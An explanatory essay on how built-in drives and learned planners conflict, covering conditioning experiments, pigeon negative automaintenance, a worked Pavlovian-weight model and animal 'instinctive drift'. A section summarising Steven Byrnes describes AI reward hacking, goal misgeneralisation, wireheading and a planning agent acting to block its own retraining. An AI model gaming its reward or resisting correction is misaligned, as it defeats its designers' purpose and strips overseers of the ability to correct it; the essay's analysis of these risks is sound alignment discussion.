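# When hardwired reward circuits and learned planners disagree in trained agents

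## Fixed rewards, built-in responses and learned control

Animals, people and some artificial agents combine built-in machinery with a controller that learns. In an animal, the built-in part includes hunger, pain and fear, as well as actions that need no practice, such as freezing or moving towards food. In an artificial agent, it is usually a rule, written by a programmer, that turns events into a score. The controller learns from experience what to expect and what to do. The two usually work well together. A hungry animal learns where the food is, goes there and eats. But sometimes they conflict. Pigeons will peck at a lit disc even when every peck stops them from getting food, a dieter may take the long way home to avoid a bakery, and programs have achieved high scores without doing what their designers intended.

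Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists study such agents under the name "reinforcement learning", which means learning to behave from signals of how good or bad things are. Collins (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the three fields use the term for different but overlapping things. Words like "reward", "habit" and "hardwired" also vary in meaning, and one small example is enough to clarify most of them.

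### Food that comes anyway and food that depends on the animal

A hungry rat is in a box with a light and a food tray. The light comes on, and ten seconds later a pellet drops into the tray, whatever the rat does. After enough repetitions, the rat responds to the light alone by salivating, nosing about in the tray or walking up to the light. This is Pavlovian conditioning, named after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs came to salivate at a sound that had regularly preceded their food. Suppose instead that the box has a lever, and the pellet drops only if the rat presses it while the light is on. If the rat learns to press the lever, it has undergone instrumental conditioning.

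The two procedures differ in contingency, meaning whether the outcome depends on what the animal does. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, make the same distinction but call it crude, since virtually every real experiment has something of both. The psychologist B. F. Skinner treated the two as separate processes and thought Pavlov's mostly involved glandular responses. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, reject both of Skinner's ideas. Animals approach and handle a cue that predicts food, and they may try to copulate with one that predicts sex. Experimenters also can't keep Pavlovian learning out of an instrumental task. In the lever box, the light still comes before the pellet, so the rat can learn that light means food while it is learning to press.

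An experimenter can also separate them the other way round with an omission schedule, which cancels the food whenever the animal makes the Pavlovian response. Sheffield, who devised the method, used it on salivating dogs. One of them, Vicki, kept salivating over 800 trials even though salivating on a trial meant no food on that trial, so she cannot have been doing it because it earned her food.

An animal normally has both Pavlovian and instrumental control. A Pavlovian response is a built-in action that a cue triggers because the cue predicts something good or bad, whether or not the action helps. Instrumental control is choosing actions based on what the agent has learned they bring about. *Pavlovian impatience* gives the everyday example of someone who takes a sip at the sight of a drink, despite having learned that declining it means feeling rested tomorrow.

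### Reward and value

Both kinds of learning need a reward signal, which is a number, or the neural counterpart of one, that a fixed rule produces to measure how good the latest event was. For the hungry rat, a pellet might yield 1 and an empty tray 0. This reward comes from a base drive, in this case hunger. A base drive is any source of reward, aversion or action that the agent did not have to learn.

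The value function is the learner's own estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, an action or a plan. The rat has to build it up from experience, and the simplest recipe, which Dayan and colleagues use, is

new v = v + η(r − v)

where v is the current value of the light, r is the reward on this trial, and η is a learning rate that sets how far one trial can shift the estimate. Let η be 0.2. The light starts out meaning nothing, so v = 0. A pellet arrives, r = 1, and v moves to 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. A second pellet takes it to 0.36, a third to about 0.49, and after ten it stands near 0.89. If the experimenter then leaves the tray empty once, v falls back to about 0.71. The quantity in brackets is the prediction error. It shrinks as the estimate improves, and a pellet that the rat fully expects teaches it nothing.

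Most tasks take more than one step, and learners of this type usually count a late reward for less than an early one. They estimate a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a pellet two steps away counts for 0.81. The prediction error then becomes r + γv(next situation) − v(present situation). Suppose the sight of a full tray already has a value of 0.5, and the experimenter installs a buzzer that sounds just before the tray fills. The rat has eaten nothing yet, so r = 0. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the value of the buzzer rises from 0 to 0.09.

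An agent can work towards distant goals because it chooses actions by their estimated value, before any reward arrives. That estimate can differ from the reward, which a fixed rule assigns only after the event. A drive that works through reward alone can therefore correct a mistake only after the agent has made it.

The best-known counterpart of the prediction error in brains is the activity of neurons that release dopamine. Collins considers the evidence strong that dopamine acts as this kind of teaching signal, though it also carries much else. She also asks what an animal's reward function is, a more awkward question that researchers often skip. They can read an artificial agent's reward function in its code, but they have to infer a rat's from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Any claim that an animal "defied its reward" therefore rests partly on a guess about what the reward was.

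### Habits and planners

Instrumental control comes in two forms, and the lever-pressing rat might be using either. It may press out of habit, because past rewards have given pressing a high stored value and the rat acts on that value without working out what will follow. Computer scientists call this model-free control. Or the rat may have a learned planner, which uses a learned model of the world to choose actions by their predicted results. In that case, the rat presses because it predicts that pressing will bring pellets, which it currently values.

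Habits and planned actions look the same until the reward loses its value. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, took the lever away, let the rats eat free pellets, and then injected some of them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. By the third such session none of the injected rats would eat the pellets. The next day the experimenters put the lever back, disconnected from the dispenser, and the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the very start, even though no press had ever been followed by illness. They had probably combined two facts, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets now mean sickness, as a planner does. Adams later varied the amount of training. After the pellets were paired with illness, rats trained with 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply, while rats trained with 500 had formed a habit and kept pressing,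 if anything more vigorously.

The evidence that actions are goal-directed after limited training is firmer than the evidence that long practice turns them into habits, at least in people. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, animals with limited training again pressed less for a flavoured drink after 45 minutes of free access to it. Recent studies have not consistently reproduced the link between long practice and habit, according to *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a weak devaluation can make a goal-directed action look like a habit, since someone who still partly wants the snack has a reason to keep pressing. Collins adds that habits and planning, as psychologists use the terms, may not correspond neatly to model-free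 and model-based computation, or to separate brain regions. It is safer to treat the terms as descriptions of how an agent arrived at a choice.

The difference between habits and planning matters when either conflicts with a drive. A habit doesn't represent where reward comes from, but a planner's model can include the source of the reward along with the lever and the tray, so the planner can predict what would happen if the agent tampered with that source.

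### Two things "hardwired" can mean

When people call hunger or fear hardwired, they may mean a fixed evaluation or a fixed response. Nearly every argument about whether a drive can control a clever learner depends on which one they mean.

A fixed evaluation determines what is good or bad but leaves the choice of action open. Sugar is good for a hungry rat, and the rat will press a lever, pull a chain or run a maze to get it, whichever the experimenter requires. A fixed response is an automatic action. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* proposes testing whether something is a reward by checking if an animal will perform an arbitrary action to obtain it. If the animal has only a set movement, like a simple organism travelling up a chemical gradient towards food, or a set reaction like freezing, there is no need to assume that it has a goal.

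Many drives supply both a fixed response and a fixed evaluation. When a person touches a hot stove, their hand jerks back before they make any decision, which is the fixed response. The pain is the fixed evaluation, and from it the person learns to avoid burns by any means that works, including wearing an oven glove.

A fixed response can have a learned trigger, like the light, which meant nothing to the rat at first. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), which applies the scheme to an artificial agent, divides a Pavlovian response into a hardwired motivational system, immediately sensitive to states like hunger and thirst, and a learned association between cue and outcome. Learning determines which cue sets off the response, but the animal's response itself is mostly innate.

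A built-in response and a learned plan can also share the same goal. A rat that has learned to associate a light with food will learn to press a lever just to switch the light on, and will then approach the light. Dayan and colleagues emphasize this result, arguing that Pavlovian and instrumental control can assign the same value to the same things, but that Pavlovian control has a small, rigid set of actions, mainly approach and withdrawal. They disagree with economists who attribute lapses of self-control to a short-sighted emotional system with its own goals. If they are right, a dieter who reaches for a cream bun may want the same things as when they planned the diet, but the sight of the bun triggers the reaching. They do not claim that this explains all impatience, since people also discount the future oddly in abstract tasks, where there is nothing to reach for.

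In *Values and actions in aversion*, Dayan and Seymour (2009) point to a drawback of flexible learning that could explain why evolution kept such crude responses. An instrumental controller can in principle learn any action it is able to try, but an animal that has to learn to avoid predators by trial and error is likely to die early. A built-in response requires no learning, though it may help, make no difference or do harm, depending on the circumstances.

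### Three ways the parts can disagree

A built-in response does the clearest harm when it blocks an action that the learner knows is better. Estes and Skinner trained rats to press a lever for food, then occasionally played a tone that ended in a brief shock. After a few pairings, the rats almost stopped pressing whenever the tone sounded and resumed when it ended, even though pressing had no effect on the shock and could still earn food. Lewon and Domjan present this as the first demonstration that a Pavlovian cue can disrupt instrumental behaviour whose payoff has not changed. It is a mild case, because food came at unpredictable intervals and a short pause cannot have lost the rats much food. The outcome may also depend on training. In the simulations in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, a cue for food boosts lever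 pressing less and less as the model receives more Pavlovian training, apparently because the built-in action displaces pressing.

A learner can also satisfy or evade a drive without serving its purpose. The learner does well by the drive's measure, or by its own estimate of that measure, so nothing overrides it. A rat that drinks saccharin gets sweetness without energy. A runner who takes a painkiller to race on a damaged ankle stops feeling the pain, but the ankle is still damaged. In *The technical alignment problem*, part of an online series on brain-like AI, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the versions of this problem that worry designers of artificial agents. In specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, the agent scores well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward rule may be sound, but the agent has learned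 to value something that merely accompanied reward. If the tray has always stood to the left of the lever, "go left" and "go to the tray" have earned a rat the same pellets, and nobody can tell from the rat's history which it has learned until someone moves the tray. Byrnes gives a more worrying pair, being punished for lying and being punished for getting caught lying.

He also points out that every possible history of reward is consistent with the unwelcome lesson that the reward signal itself is what is good. An agent that has learned this and can reach the mechanism that produces its reward has a motive for wireheading, which means acting directly on that mechanism to get reward.

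Finally, a learner that plans fairly well may act to stop the drive from retraining it. Suppose it values some outcome and predicts that the next round of reward will change its values so that it does less to bring that outcome about. It judges this change by its current values, so it prefers to prevent it. A person who refuses to try an addictive drug for fear of coming to want it reasons in much the same way, and most of us would call that sensible. Byrnes borrows an example from Scott Alexander in which aliens arrive, explain that they created us and meant us to eat our children, and offer to correct the mistake. We would understand their intention completely and still do everything we could to resist the correction.

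Byrnes argues that an artificial agent's values are more or less random early in training, when it is too incompetent to protect them. By the time it is competent enough, it needs to approve of being corrected, because he does not think a highly intelligent agent that wants to interfere with correction can realistically be stopped. His argument rests on the logic of planning, not on an experiment, and it applies only to agents that care about the future and can foresee their own retraining.

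Each of these conflicts raises the question of whether the drive or the learned planner prevails, and by what mechanism. A drive has authority if it still changes what the agent does or wants when the planner alone would do otherwise. By that standard, fear had authority over Estes and Skinner's rats, although it did not benefit them. A second question is what kind of design lets a drive keep its authority over a more capable learner. A fixed response does not depend on the learner's estimates, so the learner cannot easily override it, but it produces the same few actions in every situation. Some designs strengthen the fixed response. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, a separate fear system keeps a memory of punishment that larger rewards cannot erase. A fixed evaluation can govern actions that neither a designer nor evolution provided for, but only through what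 the learner has learned from it.

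## Pigeons that peck although pecking cancels their food

Sheffield's dogs kept salivating on an omission schedule even though it lost them food, but few people would expect a dog to have much control over a gland. Skinner and his associates, however, built the science of instrumental conditioning largely on the rat's lever press and the pigeon's peck, which they chose as models of behaviour that depends on its results. If a pigeon can't hold back a peck that cancels its own grain, we can't explain the failure by saying that the response is glandular.

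### How a lit disc comes to attract pecks

The usual apparatus is a box with a small disc in one wall, called a key, that can light up and registers pecks. Below it is a feeder that opens for a few seconds so the bird can eat grain. In the 1960s, an experimenter who wanted a pigeon to peck the key first had to shape its behavior by rewarding movements that came closer and closer to a peck. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins skipped this step. They lit the key and then opened the feeder regardless of what the bird did, a procedure that became known as autoshaping. Lewon and Domjan report that 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the lit key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. According to Dayan and colleagues, pigeons come to peck reliably in less time with autoshaping than with the instrumental method, which feeds them only on trials when they peck.

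Accidental reward can't explain a bird's first peck, though it might explain later ones if grain happened to arrive just after the bird pecked. Brown and Jenkins therefore focused on how soon each bird first pecked. Birds that saw the light just before the grain pecked sooner than birds that saw it after the grain or at unrelated times, and birds in those comparison groups did not reliably peck at all.

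The light also has to predict food, not just coincide with it. Wessells (1974), in *An Experimental Analysis of Some Behavior-Environment Interactions in Autoshaping with Pigeons*, describes an experiment by Gamzu and Williams in which grain came about once every 33 seconds, at the same rate whether the key was lit or dark. Roughly a quarter of the lights coincided with grain, yet the birds did not learn to peck. Other birds got grain only while the key was lit, with just as many pairings, and they pecked at high rates. When Gamzu and Williams moved these birds to the first arrangement, their pecking soon died down. They had been pecking so often at the time of the move that grain must regularly have followed a peck, so if accidental reward had been the cause, they should have kept pecking.

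The pecks look like eating. In work by Jenkins and Moore that Wessells also reviews, hungry pigeons struck a light that predicted grain with short, forceful pecks, often with the beak wide open, as they do with grain. Thirsty pigeons approached a light that predicted water more slowly and made licking and swallowing movements. When birds that were both hungry and thirsty saw one light before grain and another before water in the same session, independent observers found that they tended to "eat" the first light and "drink" the second. The difference depended on which outcome each light predicted, not on the bird's general state, which was the same for both lights.

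### When every peck costs a meal

In 1969 Williams and Williams kept the six-second light and the grain that followed it, but added an omission schedule, under which a peck at the lit key turned off the light and cancelled the grain on that trial. A pigeon that never pecked would have been fed every time. Ten birds were on this schedule from their first pairing of light and grain, so pecking at the light had never earned them food. Lewon and Domjan report that all ten started pecking anyway, and nine kept it up. Three more birds had already been trained on the key. The omission schedule reduced their pecking slightly, and they continued for more than 1,000 trials. This result is called negative automaintenance: the pairing of light with food maintains the pecking, even though pecking is negatively related to getting fed.

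Because a single peck cancelled the grain, the share of trials with a peck is also the share of food lost. This share varied widely between birds. One of the thirteen, P19, collected more than 90% of the grain on offer, according to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014). A comparison in Schwartz's *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* implies that ten of the thirteen pecked on fewer than 47% of trials. Most of the birds therefore kept more than half of their food, though they lost a good deal of it for no benefit.

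In 1972, Schwartz looked for a hidden reward that might explain the pecking. In the original procedure, the key went dark when the grain arrived, so birds that didn't peck learned that darkness goes with food. A peck also made the key go dark, so the pigeons may have been pecking for the darkness, as rats will work for a light that predicts food. This would also explain why the original birds' pecking came in waves, since each bout of pecking would break the link between darkness and grain, and each pause would restore it.

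To test this, Schwartz took four untrained pigeons and left the key lit until the feeder had closed, so that darkness now came with the end of the meal. For two of the birds, a peck still turned the key off. For the other two, a peck cancelled the grain but the key stayed lit for its full six seconds, so pecking changed nothing the bird could see. If darkness had been the reward, pecking should have fallen sharply. But the first two birds pecked on 50% and 47% of trials, and the second two pecked more, on 66% and 65%. At least in these four pigeons, then, the darkening key was not the reason for the pecking.

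### What the birds do learn

In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams tested whether pigeons can learn that pecking cancels their food, since the connection between six seconds of light, a peck and no grain might be too loose for a bird to pick up. Each of their eight pigeons saw a red key on some trials and a white key on others. Pecking the red key cancelled the grain, while pecking the white key had no effect. The experimenters matched how often grain followed white to how often the bird actually got it after red. The two colours therefore predicted food equally well, and any difference in pecking had to come from what the pecks did. All eight birds pecked substantially more at white. They also preferred white when both keys lit up together, and their behaviour shifted when the experimenters swapped the colours.

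Williams and Williams had already found that the birds could use such knowledge if they had something else to peck. In one experiment, a second key turned on and off with the first, but pecking it did not cancel the food. The pigeons mostly pecked this harmless key and so collected more grain. When the experimenters reversed the two keys without warning, the birds soon switched. Lesaint and colleagues describe a further test with a third key that was always lit. Pigeons pecked it when it was the only key available, but when they also had a key that lit up only before food, they kept pecking that one.

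A pigeon can learn which of two keys cancels its grain and peck the other one instead, but it has far more trouble not pecking at all. So a failure to learn the rule can't fully explain why pigeons keep pecking.

Measurements of peck duration suggest why consequences only partly control pecking. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams timed how long the beak stayed in contact with the key. On the omission schedule, almost every peck lasted less than 20 milliseconds. Pecks that earned food, either after a set number of pecks or after a set time, generally lasted two to five times as long. A bird's first pecks were short in every procedure. Making reward depend on peck duration affected how often the birds made long pecks, but not how often they made short ones.

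Schwartz and Williams concluded that the short peck comes from the pigeon's normal way of feeding and is increased directly by food, whereas the long peck depends on its consequences. If they are right, the key has been recording two actions as one, and an omission schedule suppresses only the long peck. This would fit the results with the red and white keys rather well, since pecking fell on the key where it cancelled food but did not disappear.

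The peck is also tied to food in particular. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), a lit key came before either grain or an electric shock, and a peck cancelled whichever was due. When the key's colour showed which was coming, the pigeons pecked on the food trials and lost their grain, but failed to peck on the shock trials and were shocked. The difference was less clear when shock was the only outcome, since the birds still pecked on about half of the trials if the shock was weak, though not at all if it was strong. Dayan and colleagues point out that omission schedules are harder to build around threats. Food almost always provokes approach, but an animal in danger may withdraw, freeze or attack, so the experimenter has no single response to penalize.

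### Experiments in which the birds stopped

Later experiments have not always found that pecking persists. In *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006), Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen put twelve pigeons on an omission schedule for 17 to 27 sessions. Before this, some had just had 14 to 16 sessions of ordinary autoshaping, some had had 168 to 237, and others had had a few sessions of instrumental training. The omission schedule virtually eliminated pecking in every condition, leaving an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. Using a mathematical model of the decline, the experimenters estimated that pecking was falling towards roughly the rate at which pigeons peck a key unrelated to food.

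Earlier experimenters had also questioned the power and generality of negative automaintenance. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* summarizes their experiment with eight pigeons, some new to the laboratory and some with years of experience. The new birds soon pecked less when pecks began to cancel food. The experienced birds took much longer, but eventually six of the eight pigeons pecked little or not at all, and they resumed pecking once it no longer canceled food.

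Part of the disagreement may be due to differences in measurement. A pecking rate doesn't give the share of trials lost, because one peck cancels the food just as ten do. With a six-second light like that of Williams and Williams, 1.3 pecks a minute would be about one peck for every eight lights, so the birds could lose at most about an eighth of their food. Schwartz's four birds lost much more than that, so measurement can't explain all of the disagreement.

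Previous training doesn't explain the difference either. Long experience slowed the decline in pecking in the experiment with eight birds. But the ten pigeons that Williams and Williams started on the omission schedule had no history of pecking, and nine of them kept pecking anyway. Some of the birds in the 2006 experiment stopped even after more than 200 sessions of autoshaping.

The procedures also differed in what a peck did to the light. Williams and Williams turned it off at once, while Sanabria and colleagues left it on for a fixed time. Schwartz also used a fixed light for two of his birds, and those two lost the most food. His comparison isn't clean, since he kept the light on while the birds were eating, which may have made it more attractive. But it still counts against the idea that a fixed light is enough to stop pigeons from pecking.

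These birds show that the built-in peck can survive an omission schedule but doesn't always, so it is too strong to say that pigeons can't learn not to peck. Any good explanation has to allow for some birds losing half their food and others losing almost none.

### A model with a built-in preference for pecking

Dayan and colleagues built a small model of the conflict in which both results are possible. On each trial, a simulated pigeon either withholds its peck, which they call N for "no go", and gets a reward r of 1, or pecks, G for "go", and gets 0. It keeps three running estimates, all of which start at zero:

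- after every trial, v becomes v + η(r − v)
- after withholding, qN becomes qN + η(r − qN)
- after pecking, qG becomes qG + η(r − qG)

The first rule is the same one the hungry rat used to learn the value of its light. In it, v is the average reward that follows the lit key, regardless of what the bird does. The other two rules update the values of actions, and each value changes only when the bird takes that action. As before, η is the learning rate.

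With instrumental control alone, the bird would choose by comparing the two action values:

p(N) = σ(µ(qN − qG))

p(N) is the probability of withholding. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability: σ(0) is one half, large positive numbers give nearly 1, and large negative numbers give nearly 0. The parameter µ sets how sharply the bird favours the better action. At µ = 0 it would choose at random, and at a very high µ it would almost always take whichever action looked even slightly better. With practice, qN approaches 1 and qG approaches 0. At µ = 5 the bird then withholds on σ(5), or more than 99%, of trials. There is no negative automaintenance in a pigeon like this.

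To get it, Dayan and colleagues gave one of the actions a bonus. A pigeon's built-in response to a sign of food is to approach and peck, so they made the pull towards pecking equal to v, the value of the light. They then divided control between the two systems with a Pavlovian weight ω, between 0 and 1. The tendencies to act become

- for withholding, (1 − ω)(qN − v)
- for pecking, (1 − ω)(qG − v) + ωv

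The terms qN − v and qG − v are called advantages. They measure how much better an action is than the average for the situation. Only the difference between the two tendencies affects the choice, so the v inside the advantages cancels out and the bonus remains:

p(N) = σ(µ((1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv))

The first term in the bracket is what the bird has learned about the consequences of its actions. The second is the pull of the light, which works against withholding a peck no matter what the bird has learned.

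Rewarding the bird for withholding can make it less likely to withhold again, as a single trial shows. Suppose η is 0.2, µ is 5 and ω is 0.8. At first all three estimates are zero, and the bird is equally likely to peck or withhold. If it withholds and gets its grain, qN and v both rise to 0.2, while qG stays at 0. The bracket is then 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.12, so the probability of withholding on the next trial falls from 0.5 to σ(−0.6), or about 0.35. With ω at 0.2, the same outcome would have raised the probability to about 0.65.

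To find where the behaviour settles, let the bird learn the action values perfectly, so that qN = 1 and qG = 0. It gets food on exactly those trials on which it withholds, so the average reward v must equal p, the share of trials on which it withholds. Putting these values into the choice rule gives

p = σ(µ(1 − ω − ωp))

The equation has exactly one solution, because as p increases, the left side rises and the right side falls (or stays level if ω is 0). At µ = 5 and ω = 0.2, p is about 0.95, and the bird loses about a twentieth of its food. Raising ω to 0.8 lowers p to about 0.38, and the bird loses more than three-fifths. At ω = 2/3 the equation becomes p = σ((µ/3)(1 − 2p)), and p = 1/2 solves it for every µ, since both sides then equal one half. The learning rate affects whether and how fast the bird reaches these levels, but not the levels themselves.

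It may seem that a more decisive bird would do better. It knows that withholding pays 1 and pecking pays 0, so surely it only needs to act on this knowledge more consistently. One can test this by raising µ. Turning the equilibrium equation round and dividing by µ gives

(1/µ) ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1 − ω − ωp

As µ grows without limit, the left side shrinks to zero unless p approaches 0 or 1. When ω is above 1/2, the right side must also shrink to zero, so p approaches (1 − ω)/ω, which is less than 1. When ω is 1/2 or less, the right side stays positive for every p below 1, so p approaches 1.

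| Pavlovian weight ω | Share of trials withheld at µ = 5 | At µ = 20 | As µ grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | above 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Raising µ, which makes choices sharper, solves the problem for a bird with a low ω and helps somewhat when ω is between 1/2 and 2/3. When ω is above 2/3, it makes matters worse, because µ sharpens the built-in preference along with the learned one.

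The reason is a loop between eating and wanting to peck. For the bird with ω = 0.8, the learned preference for withholding contributes 1 − ω, or 0.2, and the pull of the light contributes 0.8v, so the two balance when v is 0.25. If the bird has recently eaten on more than a quarter of trials, v is above 0.25 and it pecks. Pecking loses it food, which lowers v until the bird withholds again. It then gets food, which raises v until it pecks again. A similar loop could explain the waves of pecking in the original experiment without assuming that darkness acts as a reward.

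The simulated bird gives up three-quarters of its food in the limiting case even though it has the right value for both actions. By the standard set out earlier, its built-in response has authority over what it has learned, and only a change in ω, not better learning, can remove that authority. The bonus's effect also depends on which action it favors. If the built-in response to the light were standing still, the same term would speed up learning on this schedule. Dayan and colleagues think similar help explains why autoshaping gets pigeons pecking so quickly when pecking does earn food.

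They expect ω to usually be fairly high, since evolution has tested the built-in responses over a very long time, but they suggest two ways it might be lowered. A supervising process, something like what people call will, could reduce ω when the response is doing harm. Or an animal could estimate how reliable its built-in responses have been in a given environment and adjust ω to match. They also suspect that habits are more vulnerable than plans to this kind of interference, because a planner explicitly predicts that pecking will cancel the food. The model can't test this prediction because its only instrumental controller is habitual. They then apply the same blend of preferences to a simulated animal crossing a maze.

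The model has modest support. Dayan and colleagues meant it as a teaching example and say that there are various ways to formalize the competition. Making the pull exactly equal to v is the simplest. They did not fit ω to any bird, but working backwards from the results gives a rough idea of the values it would need. With µ held at 5, Schwartz's four pigeons, which pecked on 47% to 66% of trials, would need an ω between about 0.64 and 0.85, and P19 would need one below 0.3. These figures depend on the choice of µ. The model also includes only one kind of peck and one key.

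### Different birds, or different experiments?

Lesaint and colleagues took up both the second key and the conflict between experiments. They started from a model they had made for rats, some of which approach a cue for food while others go to where the food arrives, and applied it to pigeons almost unchanged. It has two parts. A planner learns what each action leads to and computes the advantage of each one, so it soon finds that pecking the costly key forfeits the grain. The other part has no idea of consequences. It attaches values to things, such as the key light or the feeder, according to how well they have predicted food, and it favours whatever action is aimed at the most valuable thing. The strength of each action is

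(1 − ω) × (the planner's advantage) + ω × (the value of the thing the action is aimed at)

The second term adds nothing for withholding a peck. Lesaint and colleagues base this exception on studies of people and animals that suggest a bias towards acting over holding back.

Because the values belong to things, the simulated birds can do what real birds did with two keys. The planner rates approaching either key equally, since either can lead to food. But grain follows the harmless key even when the bird pecks it, so that key gains the higher value and attracts the pecks. After a reversal, its value falls, the other key's value rises, and the bird switches. Reproducing the result with the permanently lit key required the further assumption that a thing loses some of its value by being present between trials, when no food comes. This assumption also keeps the simulated birds from becoming attached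 to the feeder. Lesaint and colleagues added the loss as a separate rule rather than having the birds learn it from what happens between trials, so here the model comes closer to describing the result than to explaining it.

Changing ω, the weight given to the built-in attraction, reproduced the conflicting experimental results. At 0.9, the simulated pigeons kept pecking and lost almost half of the 50 meals in a session, like many of Williams and Williams's birds. At 0.2, they pecked a little at first, while exploring, and then stopped, like the birds of Sanabria and colleagues. P19 belonged with the second group. The simulations differed only in ω and one starting value, which represented earlier training. On this account, both experiments' findings were correct for the pigeons they tested, and the birds that lost so much food did so because they gave more weight to the built-in attraction.

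This is suggestive evidence at best. Lesaint and colleagues set the parameters by hand, because the published results were not precise enough for an automatic fit, and they aimed only for a qualitative match. They used the same simulated task for both experiments, although the real procedures differed, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the birds. They also had no independent measure of a pigeon's ω, and chose the value that produced the pecking it was supposed to explain.

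For ω to account for the whole conflict, nearly all of the thirteen pigeons in the 1969 experiment must also have had a high weight and nearly all of the twelve in the 2006 experiment a low one. Two samples from the same population would hardly ever divide like that by chance. Even if half of all pigeons had a low weight, the odds against drawing twelve of them in a row would be about 4,000 to 1. The flocks would have to have differed from the start, and Lesaint and colleagues do say that breeding, housing and training could shift the parameters. They call their explanation plausible but possibly partial, which seems right. Individual birds certainly differ, since P19 and its neighbours faced the same light and the same rule, but the difference between the two laboratories probably has some further cause. One way to find out would be to estimate each pigeon's ω from another task before putting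 the bird on the omission schedule.

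## Animals that cannot stop approaching food

A pigeon new to an omission schedule has not yet learned a better habit that pecking could displace. Other animals learn a task that earns them food, do it well for a while, and then start disrupting it with feeding movements. These cases are harder to explain, because practice should have made the task easier.

### Coins that a pig will not carry

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes the best-known examples. The Brelands ran a company in Arkansas that trained animals for zoos, fairs, shop displays and television, and by then they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. Most of the training succeeded, but the failures had a pattern.

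For one display, the trainers wanted a raccoon to put coins in a metal box. They first fed it for picking up a single coin, which it learned easily. When they then required it to drop the coin into the box, it had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before releasing it and getting its food. When the trainers required two coins per reward, the raccoon rubbed them together and dipped them into the box, sometimes for minutes at a time. The rubbing brought no food and got worse with time, and the trainers gave up on the display.

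Pigs had to carry large wooden coins several feet to a "piggy bank", usually four or five coins for each reward. At first a pig would run for a coin, carry it quickly to the bank and run back for the next. Over the following weeks it slowed down. It might still run eagerly to each coin, but on the way back it would drop the coin, root at it, toss it in the air and root at it again. This happened with pig after pig. The trainers suspected a lack of appetite and made the pigs much hungrier, but the rooting got stronger. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food for the day.

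Breland and Breland named this "instinctive drift", because the learned action gives way to movements the species uses to get food. Pigs root for food in the ground, and rubbing may help a raccoon get the shell off a crayfish. These movements take more effort than the trained ones and delay the meal, so laziness can't be the reason for them.

Their evidence consists of trainers' observations, selected from a larger number, without control animals or daily records. Conditions also changed as the animals practiced. The raccoon's trouble deepened as its task got harder. Chickens that had learned to peck stationary plastic capsules off a slide often began to grab and shake them when the capsules came rolling down, and about a fifth of the birds could never be used because they dragged the capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor. Other chickens had learned to play a miniature baseball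 game from inside a cage, pulling a loop to swing the bat. When the trainers removed the cage to take photographs, the birds chased the ball all over the field, although they had never been able to touch it before. A small moving object can apparently set off the response at once, without a slow decline in the trained behavior.

The pigs are the best evidence that performance declines with practice, since they kept getting worse for weeks at a task they had already mastered. Rooting still causes problems for experimenters. *A Touchscreen Device for Behavioral Testing in Pigs* (2022) reports that the animals broke the first version of the equipment, but that only shows the equipment wasn't sturdy enough and doesn't confirm the decline.

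### Food that retreats from a chick

The pigs could still earn food by doing the job slowly. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put chicks in a runway where they could not reach the food by going towards it.

He tested 40 hungry chicks, a few days old at the start, one at a time with a cup they had already learned to eat from. Light sensors tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 control chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so a chick that started 7.6 cm from the cup could catch it by walking 15.2 cm. For the other 20, the cup moved twice as far as the chick. Every step towards the cup left the chick one step farther from it, and the chick could eat only by walking away and letting the cup catch up.

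Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and a minute per trial to reach the food. The two control groups succeeded on 94% and 99% of trials. The experimental chicks succeeded on 35% when only the cup moved, and on 22% when everything they could see moved with it. When Hershberger switched the motor off at the end, every group reached the food on at least 96% of trials, so the chicks had not lost their appetite or their ability to walk to a cup.

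The chicks for which only the cup moved also got worse with practice. A piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the place where chick and cup would meet, and the chicks learned to walk to the tape, turn round and eat. At some stage all but one succeeded four times in a row from the farthest starting point. But as they got better they began to turn too early, and a chick that had turned to face the cup always chased it away. The tape seems to have worked like the second, harmless key in the pigeon experiments. The chicks could learn to move away from food as long as they had something else to approach, but eventually they went back to approaching the food.

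One chick in the fully moving surroundings reached the food on 54 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the runway with its head held high, apparently ignoring the cup, until the tape was directly in front of it, and then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head too soon or too late, it chased the cup like the others, so it had learned to avoid triggering the approach but not to stop approaching.

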